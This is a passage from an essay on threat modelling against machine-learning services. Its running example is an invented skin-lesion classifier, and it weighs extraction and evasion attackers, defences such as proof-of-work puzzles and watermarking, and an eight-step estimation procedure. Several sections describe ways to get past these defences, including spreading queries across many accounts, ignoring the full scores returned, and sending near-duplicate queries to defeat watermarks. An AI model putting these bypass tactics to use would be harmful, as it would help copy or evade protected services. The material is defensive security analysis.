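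More recent work may not fill the gap. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes interviews with industry professionals, partly inspired by Siva Kumar and colleagues' study. The interview hypotheses concern worries, training, company policies and obstacles such as time and money, not what outsiders can access.

### Simple attacks on real systems

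In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics instead of the algorithms that researchers study. Many of those algorithms calculate a gradient to find the small changes to an input that most increase the model's error.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a few of the remaining pages and found tricks that people have used for decades.

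The sample of 9,000 pages includes only those that made the detector uncertain. If an attacker optimised a page well enough, the detector would confidently label it harmless and it would not be in the sample. The sample is therefore better evidence that simple attacks are common than that sophisticated ones are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

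In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped neither team, and the number of queries was a poor measure of how long each team took.

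Outsiders often deal with more than one model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. The result isn't immediate, so a spammer gets little feedback. Network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in internet traffic, are harder still to query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that nobody designs them to answer outsiders, and argues that the most practical attacks alter traffic blindly. A prediction API gives its clients much more feedback because it returns an answer to each query.

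All of this evidence concerns evasion and not copying, for which the answers to ordinary inputs can be enough.

### What incident records include

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), journalists, users and researchers submit its entries. They can report a chatbot that insults a customer, but they cannot see a competitor send 50,000 photographs to a classifier. The database would therefore probably contain few extraction attacks even if there were many.

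*ATLAS*, the American research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, focuses on security. It had 13 case studies when MITRE launched its website in June 2021. The security company Trend Micro later counted 31 accepted since 2020, and EC-Council, which trains security professionals, has more recently counted 57.

Much of this growth may come from better reporting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies helped to add or update more than 20 case studies and made it easier to submit new ones. Most of the companies are large banks, technology firms and security firms, so attacks on a business the size of the skin company are less likely to reach the catalogue.

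MITRE lists academic research and demonstrations by security teams among its sources, along with real-world observations, although EC-Council calls all 57 "real-world case studies". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from this catalogue, and had a category for attacks that academics had carried out without malice, sometimes against real products. Such a case is useful to a defender because it shows that an outsider had enough access for the attack to work, but it doesn't show that any criminal has tried it.

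Neither collection can give the rate of attacks, which would require knowing how many systems were exposed and how many attacks went unnoticed. Surveys of security breaches can at least compare one year with the next. IBM's 2026 report, as cited in *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), found that the share of breaches involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13% to 21%. This figure doesn't separate clients who misused a prediction API from intruders who stole files, so it doesn't show that clients have become more dangerous.

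Intruders can also get a client's access by stealing credentials. According to *Governing at Machine Speed*, in March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a program that companies use to connect to AI models, and collected credentials from thousands of organisations. If these included keys to a model service, the attackers could send queries from honest clients' accounts at those clients' expense.

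## Is it safer to assume the strongest attacker?

Since surveys and incident records leave a company unsure which attackers it faces, it could plan for the strongest one it can imagine instead of guessing. For the skin company, this might be a competitor who has unlabelled photographs from the clinics, controls thousands of accounts and knows how every defence works.

### Why plan for the worst case

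Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak sooner or later, but a key is a small secret that its owner can replace. The skin company assumes that no outsider has clinic photographs, but it can't replace leaked photographs as it could a key, because its patients stay the same. If a nurse leaves with a folder of them, the company may never find out.

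Attackers also improve. Researchers copying a CIFAR-10 classifier from its top labels used 100,000 pictures in 2019 but 5,000 in 2025, and the later copy was far better.

Testing a defence against a weak attacker also provides little evidence of how it would perform against a strong one, partly because of the order in which the two sides move. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that an attacker who settles on a method without using the company's model produces inputs with a fixed distribution. The company can collect a sample and train a filter on it. An attacker who moves second can design inputs around the defended model, so the filter has no fixed distribution to learn. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated several detectors of manipulated pictures in this way.

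Atli and colleagues are similarly pessimistic. They conclude that a strong but realistic attacker can copy complex models unnoticed, and that a business selling large numbers of cheap queries can't prevent it. They think logins and rate limits only slow the attacker down.

The comparison with ciphers is less helpful here. A cipher's designer can assume a strong attacker and still rely on the key. A company has no equivalent when an attacker's queries look exactly like honest ones. By assuming the strongest attacker, it can learn that filters will fail, but not what to use instead.

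### What the worst case costs honest clients

One option is to make everyone's answers less reliable. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, compare how much this harms honest clients and the attacker. They measure how often honest clients get the answer the undefended model would have given, and how often the attacker's copy agrees with that model.

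Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question, and the company answers at random on a set of inputs that makes up a share $2\varepsilon$ of all queries. Half of those answers are wrong, so honest clients score $1-\varepsilon$. The attacker can't distinguish the real model from one that gives the opposite answer throughout the set. If it picks one of the two at random, its average score is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\,(1-2\varepsilon)=1-\varepsilon.$$

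If the skin company randomised a fifth of its answers about whether a mole is malignant, honest clients would get wrong answers 10% of the time, and the copy would also be wrong 10% of the time on average. The attacker could do better with a little outside information, such as a dermatologist's opinion on a few photographs from the set.

This calculation assumes that attackers and honest clients send the same inputs. In another of Xian and colleagues' examples, most of the attacker's queries fell on one side of the boundary between the two classes. The defence left honest clients with a score of 98% and the attacker with 90%. A company can therefore hurt attackers more than honest clients if it knows how their inputs differ, but this means guessing about their data again.

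Preparing for the strongest attacker can have a serious drawback with evasion too. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures by eleven percentage points.

### Strong attackers in unrealistic games

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most papers on defending against manipulated inputs study "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any real security problem. Many of these papers let the attacker know everything about the model, but hand it a picture and allow only tiny changes. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five rules about what an attacker may send:

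- a given picture with changes that nobody can see
- a given picture with any changes that keep its content
- anything that looks like a real input to a person
- anything with the required content, such as malware that still works
- anything at all.

One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers don't mind a cropped picture or a recording of somebody's television, so the streamer doesn't need to hide the changes. People already evade filters this way. An attack that hides a command to a voice assistant in an innocent-sounding advertisement needs more special conditions. There must be somebody in the room who would otherwise get suspicious, and the assistant must not confirm the command aloud.

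The clinic that wants to bill an insurer for removing a harmless mole doesn't have to alter any pixels either, because it could upload a photograph of another patient's melanoma. The classifier would label that photograph correctly, so no defence against evasion would help. If the skin company had given up eleven points of accuracy to resist invisible changes, it would have made the service worse for honest clients without making this fraud any harder. Comparing the photograph with earlier ones of the same patient would probably help more.

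This argument doesn't justify assuming that attackers are weak. The pirate in the boxing example knows less about the model than the attacker in a typical paper, but can change the input far more. "Strongest" has no single meaning when attackers differ in their knowledge, their data and what they can send. A company that prepares for the extreme case of one of these may overlook the other two.

Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing real example. This could favour attacks that people have already noticed, and a company may never notice that someone has copied its model. For language models, at least, the copying campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026 would now be an obvious example. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should consider future threats, but want research to lean towards real situations. They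 don't extend their criticism to older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, which they think often had realistic attackers.

They also think a useful threat model shouldn't let one side always win. An attacker who sends exactly what honest clients send always beats a filter. That is a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but a designer can't learn much by testing a filter against this attacker.

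### Impossible to detect, but how much does it gain?

Shafran and colleagues write that the practical threat from copying is often exaggerated, because the attacker's costs are comparable to the owner's. Atli and colleagues consider the attacker plausible and impossible to detect. These claims are compatible, because Shafran and colleagues ask whether the attacker saves money, while Atli and colleagues ask whether the company can recognise the attacker.

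An attacker with unlabelled pictures from the training distribution can send queries that look like those of honest clients, so the company can't filter them out. The attacker gets labels in return, but in Shafran and colleagues' experiments these were no more useful than correct labels from another source.

How much this attacker gains depends on what labels cost elsewhere. If it has $n$ pictures, another labeller charges $\ell$ for each and the service charges $q$, it saves

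$$n(\ell-q).$$

The attacker needs the pictures whether the labels come from the service or from people, so the cost of collecting them doesn't affect the saving. At Google Cloud's listed image prices, labels for 50,000 pictures cost about $74. Amazon's labellers would charge 4 cents per picture to label cats and trucks, or $2,000 in total, so the attacker saves about $1,900. If a dermatologist charged $2 to diagnose a photograph, labels for the same number of skin pictures would cost $100,000, and the attacker would save nearly all of it. The company can't detect the attack in either case, but only the second saving is large enough to finance a competitor.

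By the same formula, a service that recognises cats could remove the saving by charging more than 4 cents a picture. The skin company would have to charge about $2. A patient worried about one mole might accept that, but a hospital with an archive to sort probably wouldn't.

Shafran and colleagues' exception for medical data may have to cover language models too. For a language model, the equivalent of a label can be a long worked solution or a computer program, which might take a person an hour to write.

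The comparison doesn't cover attackers who copy a model to prepare an evasion attack. They need to know where this particular model goes wrong, which a hired dermatologist can't tell them, so they may still have reason to copy it even when labels are cheap elsewhere.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Some defences treat all clients alike, so they seem to need no guess about the attacker's data. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for attackers whose data may resemble the training set. The defence replaces the company's model with one that gives nearly the same answers but is meant to be harder to copy.

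Call the original model $f$, the replacement $d$ and the attacker's copy $s$, and let $L$ measure how much two models' answers to an input differ. The company looks for the replacement that solves

$$\min_{d}\,\max_{s}\left[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,L(f(x),d(x))-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,L(s(x),d(x))\right],$$

where $Q$ is the attacker's query distribution. The first term keeps the replacement close to the original. The second, with weight $\lambda$, rewards the company when the copy fails to match the replacement. The problem has two levels because the attacker trains the best copy it can of every replacement the company considers. Xian and colleagues had already described copying and defence as a two-level problem in 2022.

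The company doesn't know $Q$, so it simulates an attacker.

1. It crops, flips, distorts and recolours its own training pictures.
2. The simulated attacker trains a copy on the replacement's answers to these altered pictures.
3. The company adjusts the replacement to stay close to the original model and the true labels on unaltered pictures, but to differ from the copy on altered ones.
4. It alternates between the second and third steps until training ends.

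The company does this with an ensemble, which averages the scores of three networks of different types. Cheng and colleagues found that an attacker copies a single network best with a network of the same type, so a mixture should be harder to copy.

The table shows the accuracy of the copies. In the first two attacks, the attacker uses generated pictures.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MISLEADER | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, MISLEADER |
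|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures, all scores | 87.4% | 40.7% | 58.7% | 15.3% |
| Generated pictures, top label only | 84.7% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| Knockoff nets | 85.4% | 54.9% | 53.0% | 28.8% |

The defence does not seem to harm honest clients. The defended service was slightly more accurate than the original on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures (95.5% compared with 94.9%), which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the ensemble.

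The first row makes the defence look stronger than it is. An attacker who receives all the scores can ignore all but the top label and use the attack in the second row. Against an attacker who picks the better of the two attacks, the defence lowers the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.4% to 71.0%, a loss of 16 points instead of 47. On CIFAR-100, the loss is 17 points.

The defence also still relies on a guess about the attacker's data, that altered training pictures are a good substitute for the attacker's queries. The tests don't show whether this holds for attackers with the best data. Two of the three attacks use generated pictures. For the third, Knockoff nets, Cheng and colleagues say that the attacker has pictures similar to the training data but don't name the collection.

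The formula suggests that the defence would do little against an attacker with pictures from $P$. If $Q$ equals $P$, both terms cover the same inputs, and the replacement has to answer them almost as the original does. An attacker with a large enough network can learn to give the same answers, which makes the second term zero. About 95% of the top labels that this attacker receives for new CIFAR-10 pictures would be correct, and Shafran and colleagues' attackers needed only correct labels.

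One of the paper's theorems covers the case where $Q$ equals $P$. It bounds how far results on a sample can differ from results on the whole distribution, but it doesn't show that the copy will be poor.

The first term also uses P to represent honest clients. The skin company's clients send badly framed phone pictures in odd light, which probably look more like the altered pictures than the originals. The company trains its model to be hard to imitate on those altered pictures. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures wouldn't reveal any harm to these clients. Cheng and colleagues also leave for future work the study of attackers who adapt to the defence.

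### Charging by what a query reveals

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, leave the answers unchanged but require a client's computer to solve a puzzle before the client can read an answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the client tries different endings until a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of bits, gives a result starting with $k$ zeros. This takes about $2^k$ attempts, or about a million when $k=20$, while the server can check the solution with one calculation.

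The difficulty depends on how much the client's queries have revealed. To estimate this for CIFAR-10, the company trains 50 models on separate parts of its data and has them vote on each query. When nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on particular training records, so it reveals less than when they are divided. This measure comes from research on differential privacy, but the company uses it only to set the difficulty, so it doesn't guarantee any privacy.

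The server adds up the cost of each account's queries and subtracts the total an honest client would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference. The table shows how this affected three attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy.

| Attacker's pictures | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
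|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (Knockoff nets) | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Generated | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The attacker with the best data made the best copy and waited 31 seconds longer. It also trained on as many unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures as it sent, which is why it needed so few answers. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that attackers may be unable to collect such pictures, but Atli and colleagues reject that assumption. Even so, Shafran and colleagues' point also applies here, because Amazon's labellers would have labelled the 8,000 pictures for $320.

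The longer times are also a weaker obstacle than they seem. The puzzles account for nearly all of the 24 hours in the second attack and about 30 of the 34 days in the third. If a rented processor costs 5 cents an hour, solving them adds about $1.20 to the second attack and about $36 to the third. At Google Cloud's listed prices, the queries would cost about $44 for the second attack and $22,500 for the third.

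An attacker can further reduce the puzzle work by using several accounts. At the growth rate in the paper, an account whose cost is 1,000 units above normal gets a puzzle more than 800 times as long as an account that is 100 units above. An attacker could therefore do far less work by splitting the excess across ten accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues propose basing each puzzle on the cost of that query alone to prevent this, but they didn't test the idea.

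They did test attackers who know about the puzzles. One chose the queries with the least uncertain answers, which made its puzzles easier but usually made its copy of the model worse. Another had data from P and knew exactly how much work each query would require. It couldn't reduce its total work much, but it was already doing about as little as an honest client.

The method assumes that honest clients send data from P in random order. A simulated honest client that did so waited 23% longer for 9,000 answers. A blurred bathroom photograph might make the teachers disagree, so a patient who sent one could wait longer than a competitor with clinic pictures, especially if the patient used an old phone. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest allowing a range of normal costs if honest clients differ a lot, but the company would then have to find out how much they differ.

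### Marking copies instead of preventing them

Since they don't expect detection to work, Atli and colleagues recommend more research on deterrence, methods that let a company prove later that somebody's model is a copy. *DAWN*, by Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), describes one such method, called watermarking. All four of its authors also worked on the paper by Atli and colleagues.

1. For each query, the service combines the input with a secret key and calculates a number that looks random.
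2. If the number falls below a threshold, which happens for a small share of queries, the service returns a false answer. The same input always gets the same answer, whoever sends it.
3. An attacker who trains on the answers also trains its copy on the false ones, and the copy remembers many of them.
4. If the company later suspects a model, it sends the marked inputs to that model in front of a judge and counts how many of the false answers come back.

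Suppose a competitor sends the skin company 50,000 photographs and the service marks 0.5% of them, or 250, with false diagnoses. An independently trained classifier might give the same false diagnosis for one in 40 of those 250, or about six. If the competitor's model matches 150, coincidence can't explain it. The company can also use the marked photographs to identify the account that received the answers.

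Szyller and colleagues report that they could mark every copy made with two kinds of attack and identify it with near certainty, while reducing the service's accuracy by between 0.03% and 0.5%. But at a rate of 0.5%, a service that diagnoses skin conditions would deliberately give false diagnoses for 5,000 of every million photographs sent by honest clients.

Watermarking depends less on the attacker's data than the other two defences, because the service marks some of whatever queries the attacker sends. But the attacker has to send enough queries. The service would mark about five of 1,000 queries, which is little evidence if the copy retains only some of those five.

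The attacker also has to trust the answers. *DynaMarks* (2022), a paper on a rival method, points out that an attacker can send several nearly identical pictures and only one will get a false label. The attacker could then keep the majority answer. Sending three versions of each of 50,000 photographs would raise the attacker's bill at Google Cloud's prices from about $74 to $224. An attacker with a few reliable diagnoses could check some of the answers directly.

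Finally, the company has to be able to query the copy. Szyller and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who keep it for private use. An insurer could process its own claims with a copied skin classifier, or a clinic could use one to prepare an evasion attack, and the company would have nothing to test. Even when the copy is on sale, proof deters only attackers who fear the consequences, and a court in one country may have little power over a competitor in another.

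## How can a provider estimate what its clients have, and test the estimate?

Even a company that plans for the strongest attacker has to choose between defences, and most defences rely on a guess about the attacker's data. The company can replace part of that guess with measurements. Some of the eight steps below come from published guidance and the others are inferred from research, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

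### Where the steps come from

Estimating what clients have is part of what security engineers call threat modelling. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines threat modelling as a process for identifying and addressing threats during a system's design and development. The standard also has principles on documenting data and on monitoring a system's behaviour after release. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide with more than 170 expert contributors, also recommends threat modelling as the first step in securing an AI system.

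NIST also defines gray-box attackers, who fall between white-box and black-box attackers because they know part of the system. Researchers commonly assume that these attackers have data with the same distribution as the training data, which is the fourth level of access. A company can use this assumption to design a test, but can't infer from it whether its own clients have such data. NIST doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because it considers this specific to each application.

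| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. List the kinds of client and every channel open to them | Guidance from NIST, ETSI and OWASP AI Exchange |
| 2. Trace each part of the training data and mark it public, purchasable or private | ETSI has a principle on documenting data; the three marks are inferred |
| 3. Have people who can't see the training data collect a substitute | Inferred |
| 4. Measure how close the substitute is to the training data and to honest traffic | A known statistical test; this use of it is inferred |
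| 5. Estimate query budgets from prices, limits and logs | Libon and colleagues |
| 6. Run attacks and defences at every level of data access | Libon and colleagues; record-keeping from OWASP AI Exchange |
| 7. Compare the attacker's cost and gain | Grosse and colleagues |
| 8. Decide in advance which findings would change the estimate | ETSI has a principle on monitoring; the specific triggers are inferred |

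### Listing clients and tracing the data

The skin company's list should include everyone who can send it photographs or read its reports, not only its paying customers. A hospital may have a bulk contract, a telemedicine app may pass on its own users' photographs, and an insurer may read the reports without sending any photographs. For each channel, the company records what a person can send, what they get back, what they need to open an account, and whether it later trains on the input.

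NIST's six capabilities make a good checklist, because clients sometimes have more than query access and control of their own inputs. If the skin company retrains on uploaded photographs, its clients also control some of the training data. If it has a button for reporting a wrong diagnosis, they may control some of the labels too.

The OWASP AI Exchange notes that a product often combines a model hosted by a supplier, a model obtained elsewhere and a model the company trained itself. It recommends recording who is responsible for each component instead of giving the whole product one label. Access should also be described separately for each component. If the skin company uses a public model to crop photographs before classifying them, an attacker can read the cropping model's parameters even though the classifier is secret.

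The second step is to find out where each part of the training data came from. Clients are at the fifth level of data access for any part that is public or that they can afford to buy.

Private data needs a further check, because other people usually have copies. The clinics keep their own files, the specialists who labelled the photographs may have saved some, and a doctor may have published a few in a journal. Searching the web for copies of a random sample would show how many have already leaked. The company should also trace the labels separately, because an attacker who finds the diagnoses in a public collection doesn't have to get them from the service.

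### Collecting a substitute

In the third step, the company measures what a stranger could gather. It gives a small team a fixed budget and a deadline, for example $600 and two weeks, and asks the team to collect the best substitute it can for the training set. The team may use the company's website, its list of forty conditions and an ordinary client account. It must not see the training data or talk to anyone who has, because knowing what the clinic photographs look like would help the team choose similar ones.

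Two or three teams working separately would show how much the result depends on luck and skill. Repeating the exercise with $6,000 would show whether more money buys better pictures or only more of them. The teams should obey the law, but they should also list sources they found and couldn't legally use, because an attacker may use them anyway.

The closest published idea is Libon and colleagues' data budget, the number of prompts an attacker has for copying a language model. They claim that good prompts are costly, which a provider could test by asking a team to write or collect prompts for a particular skill and recording the cost of each usable one.

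The exercise gives only a lower bound on what clients could have. A competitor may already own an archive of skin photographs that two weeks of searching won't reveal. It makes sense to ask the company's sales staff, who may know which customers and rivals have such archives.

### Testing how close the substitute is

The company can compare the substitute with the real data by training a classifier to tell them apart. If even a good classifier can't, the two collections may be very similar. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the method in five steps.

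1. Take equal numbers of pictures from the two collections and label each with its origin.
2. Mix them and split them at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict where a picture came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Calculate how likely that accuracy would be if both collections came from the same source.

If the sources are the same, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on $n$ test pictures roughly follows a bell curve with mean $\frac12$ and variance $\frac{1}{4n}$. With 1,000 test pictures, its accuracy would exceed 52.6% only about 5% of the time. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the method on pictures of faces with positive and negative expressions, it detected the difference in 99.7% of trials, using 201 test pictures. When both collections had the same mix of expressions, it detected a difference in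 0.2% of trials.

Smaller differences take more test pictures to detect. Suppose a classifier would be right 53% of the time in the long run. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test with 1,000 pictures and a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference about 60% of the time, and one with 4,000 pictures would detect it about 98% of the time. A more flexible classifier can detect subtler differences, but it needs more pictures for training, which leaves fewer for the test.

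The formulas assume that the pictures are independent. If the same patient appears in both parts, the classifier may recognise the patient instead of learning how the collections differ. The skin company should therefore put all of a patient's photographs in the same part.

### Why the accuracy gives only a lower bound

Let $S$ be the distribution of the substitute pictures and $A$ the set of pictures that the classifier calls substitutes. With equal numbers from each source, its expected accuracy is

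$$\text{acc}=\tfrac12 S(A)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl(S(A)-P(A)\bigr).$$

The difference $S(A)-P(A)$ can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference for any set and also limits how well a filter can work. Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(S,P)\ge 2\,\text{acc}-1.$$

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (Tang, 2020) gives this inequality for a classifier that distinguishes real data from a generator's output. An accuracy of 85% means the distance is at least 0.7, while 50% means only that it is at least zero, which is true of any two collections. The classifier uses one set $A$, and a better classifier might use a set that separates the sources more clearly.

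*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) shows how easily a test can miss a real difference. Its example uses 10,000 lists of 12 numbers from each of two sources, which were identical except that two of the numbers were shifted in 1% of the second source's lists. A classifier estimated the probability that each list came from the second source. When it chose that source for every probability above 50%, it did no better than guessing. Raising the cutoff to 70% picked out 75 lists from the second source and only 13 from the first, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance.

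Michel and Näf also correct the bound for sampling error. If the classifier correctly identifies a share $a_1$ of $n$ substitute pictures and a share $a_0$ of $n$ clinic pictures, the distance is, with about 95% confidence, at least

$$a_1+a_0-1-1.645\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)+a_0(1-a_0)}{n}}.$$

For example, if it identifies 88% of 1,000 substitutes and 82% of 1,000 clinic pictures, the bound falls from 0.70 to about 0.67.

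A substitute can be useful for copying even when the measured distance is large. If every picture from the web had a thin grey border, a classifier could tell the two collections apart perfectly, but a copy trained on those pictures might be nearly as good as one trained without the borders. The company should repeat the test after cropping, resizing and compressing both collections in the same way. It should also look at the pictures that the classifier identified most confidently, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend as a way to see where two sources differ. The company can only find out how useful the substitute is by trying to copy the model with it.

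The skin company needs three comparisons:

- **The substitute and the clinic photographs.** This gives a first indication of how close an attacker can get to the training distribution.
- **The substitute and logged honest traffic.** If the classifier is 85% accurate here, it could serve as a filter whose true-positive rate is 70 percentage points above its false-positive rate. If it is 50% accurate, this filter won't work, though another might.
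- **The clinic photographs and logged honest traffic.** A large difference warns the company that a false-positive rate measured on clinic photographs won't apply to its clients' photographs.

The second result applies to an attacker who sends the whole substitute. An attacker who sends only the photographs that look most like ordinary uploads would be harder to detect.

### Estimating the query budget

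Libon and colleagues list several things that limit an attacker's queries in practice: its money, the provider's quotas and monitoring, and its ability to get around them. If the attacker has $M$ dollars for queries, each costs $q$, and it can run $k$ accounts with a monthly limit of $L$ queries for $T$ months, a first estimate is

$$\min\left(\frac{M}{q},\;kLT\right).$$

An attacker with $300 can buy 30,000 answers at one cent each. If each account can send 1,000 photographs a month, the attacker needs ten accounts for three months.

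The number of accounts an attacker can open is the hardest thing to estimate. The company could ask a colleague to open as many as possible until its own checks stop them. If the colleague opens ten, an attacker can probably open at least ten, and a professional reseller may open thousands. The company can use its logs to see what existing accounts send and which ones share a payment card or device. It should look at the whole range of volumes, not only the average.

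OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* lists controls that change this estimate, including rate limits, access control, monitoring, and handling of suspicious series of inputs. According to the same guide, limits on access and volume help less when the attacker can prepare the attack on the same model or a similar one, so for evasion the company should also search for public skin classifiers.

### Running the attacks

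The sixth step is to try copying, membership inference and evasion with each level of data. A company can do this better than outside researchers because it has data from P. The skin company could use a generator for the first level, everyday photographs for the second and the teams' substitute for the third. For the fourth, it could train a test version of the model without one clinic's photographs, then give the attacker those photographs but not their diagnoses. For the fifth, it would give the attacker a random tenth of the training records.

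At each level, the company tries several query budgets, with and without the defence. It records the copy's accuracy, the share of queries flagged and the harm to honest clients. The simulated attacker should know about the defence and try to avoid it. Libon and colleagues call for tests like these that vary the attacker's queries, prompts and interface.

The company should report all the results instead of an average or the most favourable one. If a filter stops everyday photographs but not the teams' substitute, the decision depends mainly on whether attackers will collect skin photographs, and an average would hide this. If a defence works at all five levels, the company hardly needs to estimate the attacker's data.

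These results don't apply to untested attacks. NIST notes that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers often rely on, and that many mitigations are used because they seem to work in practice. The OWASP AI Exchange adds that results depend on the data, threat model, model version, configuration and operating context, and recommends recording all of these with each result. Without that record, a provider couldn't tell a year later whether a 93% detection rate was measured on the current service.

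### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a team finds 30,000 public skin photographs at an average cost of 2 cents each, the skin company charges 1 cent per query, and a specialist charges $2 for a diagnosis.

| | Labels from the service | Labels from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 30,000 photographs | $600 | $600 |
| Labelling them | $300 | $60,000 |
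| Total | $900 | $60,600 |

Grosse and colleagues assume that people attack a system only if the benefit exceeds the cost. A competitor that wants labels for these photographs saves $59,700 by using the service, so the attack is worthwhile even if the labels are somewhat worse than a specialist's.

The company is considering a filter that flags 93% of queries with unrelated pictures, but only 7% of queries that match honest traffic. It would therefore also flag 7% of honest clients' photographs. The company thinks that 80% of attackers would send matching photographs and 20% would send unrelated ones. If both groups send the same number of queries, the expected flag rate is

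$$0.2\times 93\%+0.8\times 7\%=24.2\%.$$

A brochure that quoted 93% would be accurate for one attacker in five. The 24% figure is also easy to misread, because it describes neither kind of attacker. One kind loses nearly all of its answers, while the other loses 7% and can replace them by collecting and sending about 2,260 more photographs, at a cost of $68.

To decide whether to install the filter, the company needs to know what the filter would prevent. Suppose a copy would cost the company $1 million, the chance that somebody will make one in a given year is 10%, and the filter would drive away $50,000 of business a year. Suppose also that the filter stops all attackers with unrelated pictures but no other attackers.

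| Share of attackers with matching photographs | Expected flag rate | Expected loss prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | $100,000 |
| 20% | 76% | $80,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $50,000 |
| 80% | 24% | $20,000 |
| 95% | 11% | $5,000 |
| 100% | 7% | $0 |

The filter is worth having only if fewer than half of attackers have matching photographs. The company should reject it whether the true share is 80% or 95%, so it doesn't need to know which is right. If a copy would cost $5 million, the break-even share would rise to 90%. The filter would then prevent $100,000 of expected losses a year at 80%, twice its cost, but only $25,000 at 95%. Because the decision would now depend on which share is right, the company should try to improve its estimate before deciding.

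The table probably makes the filter look better than it is. It counts all copies as equally harmful, although unrelated pictures would probably make a worse copy. It also keeps the share fixed, but an attacker whose everyday photographs are rejected can collect skin photographs for $600. Once the filter is in place, the share could rise towards 100%, in which case the filter would prevent almost nothing.

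The company should therefore plan for an attacker with public skin photographs. Whether it should also plan for one with clinic photographs depends on how much they improve a copy's accuracy. If the sixth step showed a rise from 76% to 80%, few competitors would bribe a nurse for them, but some might for a rise from 60% to 80%. This reasoning applies less well to people who attack out of curiosity or to prepare insurance fraud.

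### When to revise the estimate

The company should write down what would change its mind before it has a reason to defend the old estimate. For the skin company, the list could include these findings:

- A new team with the same budget collects a substitute that makes a copy at least five points more accurate than before.
- Somebody publishes a large collection of skin photographs or a good skin classifier.
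- A former employee, clinic or supplier leaks training data.
- The company catches an attacker with better data or more accounts than it assumed.
- Researchers publish an attack that needs a tenth as many queries.
- The company changes its prices, limits or model, or returns more scores.
- A two-sample test finds that this month's honest traffic differs noticeably from last month's.

The last item needs a threshold based on the size of the difference, because with enough photographs a test will detect even a trivial change, such as one phone camera becoming slightly more popular. Liu and colleagues recommend regularly recalibrating a detector on honest traffic and checking it against a recent sample that wasn't used to set its threshold. They also suggest adding information that their detector doesn't use, such as timestamps and account details.

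### Limits on what a company can keep

Several steps use logged traffic, which for the skin company consists of photographs of patients. The company may have promised to delete them after answering, and the law may restrict their use for other purposes. It could ask some clients for permission to keep their photographs, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. For example, somebody with an embarrassing rash is probably less likely to agree than somebody with a mole on the arm.

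The company could also run the two-sample test on photographs as they arrive and keep only the results. This protects patients' privacy better, but prevents the company from repeating the test later with a better classifier. Keeping a numerical summary of each photograph is a compromise, though the company would have to check that nobody could identify a patient from it. Deleting records after a month would make it hard to notice an attacker who sends a few photographs a day for a year.

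### Attackers that nobody caught

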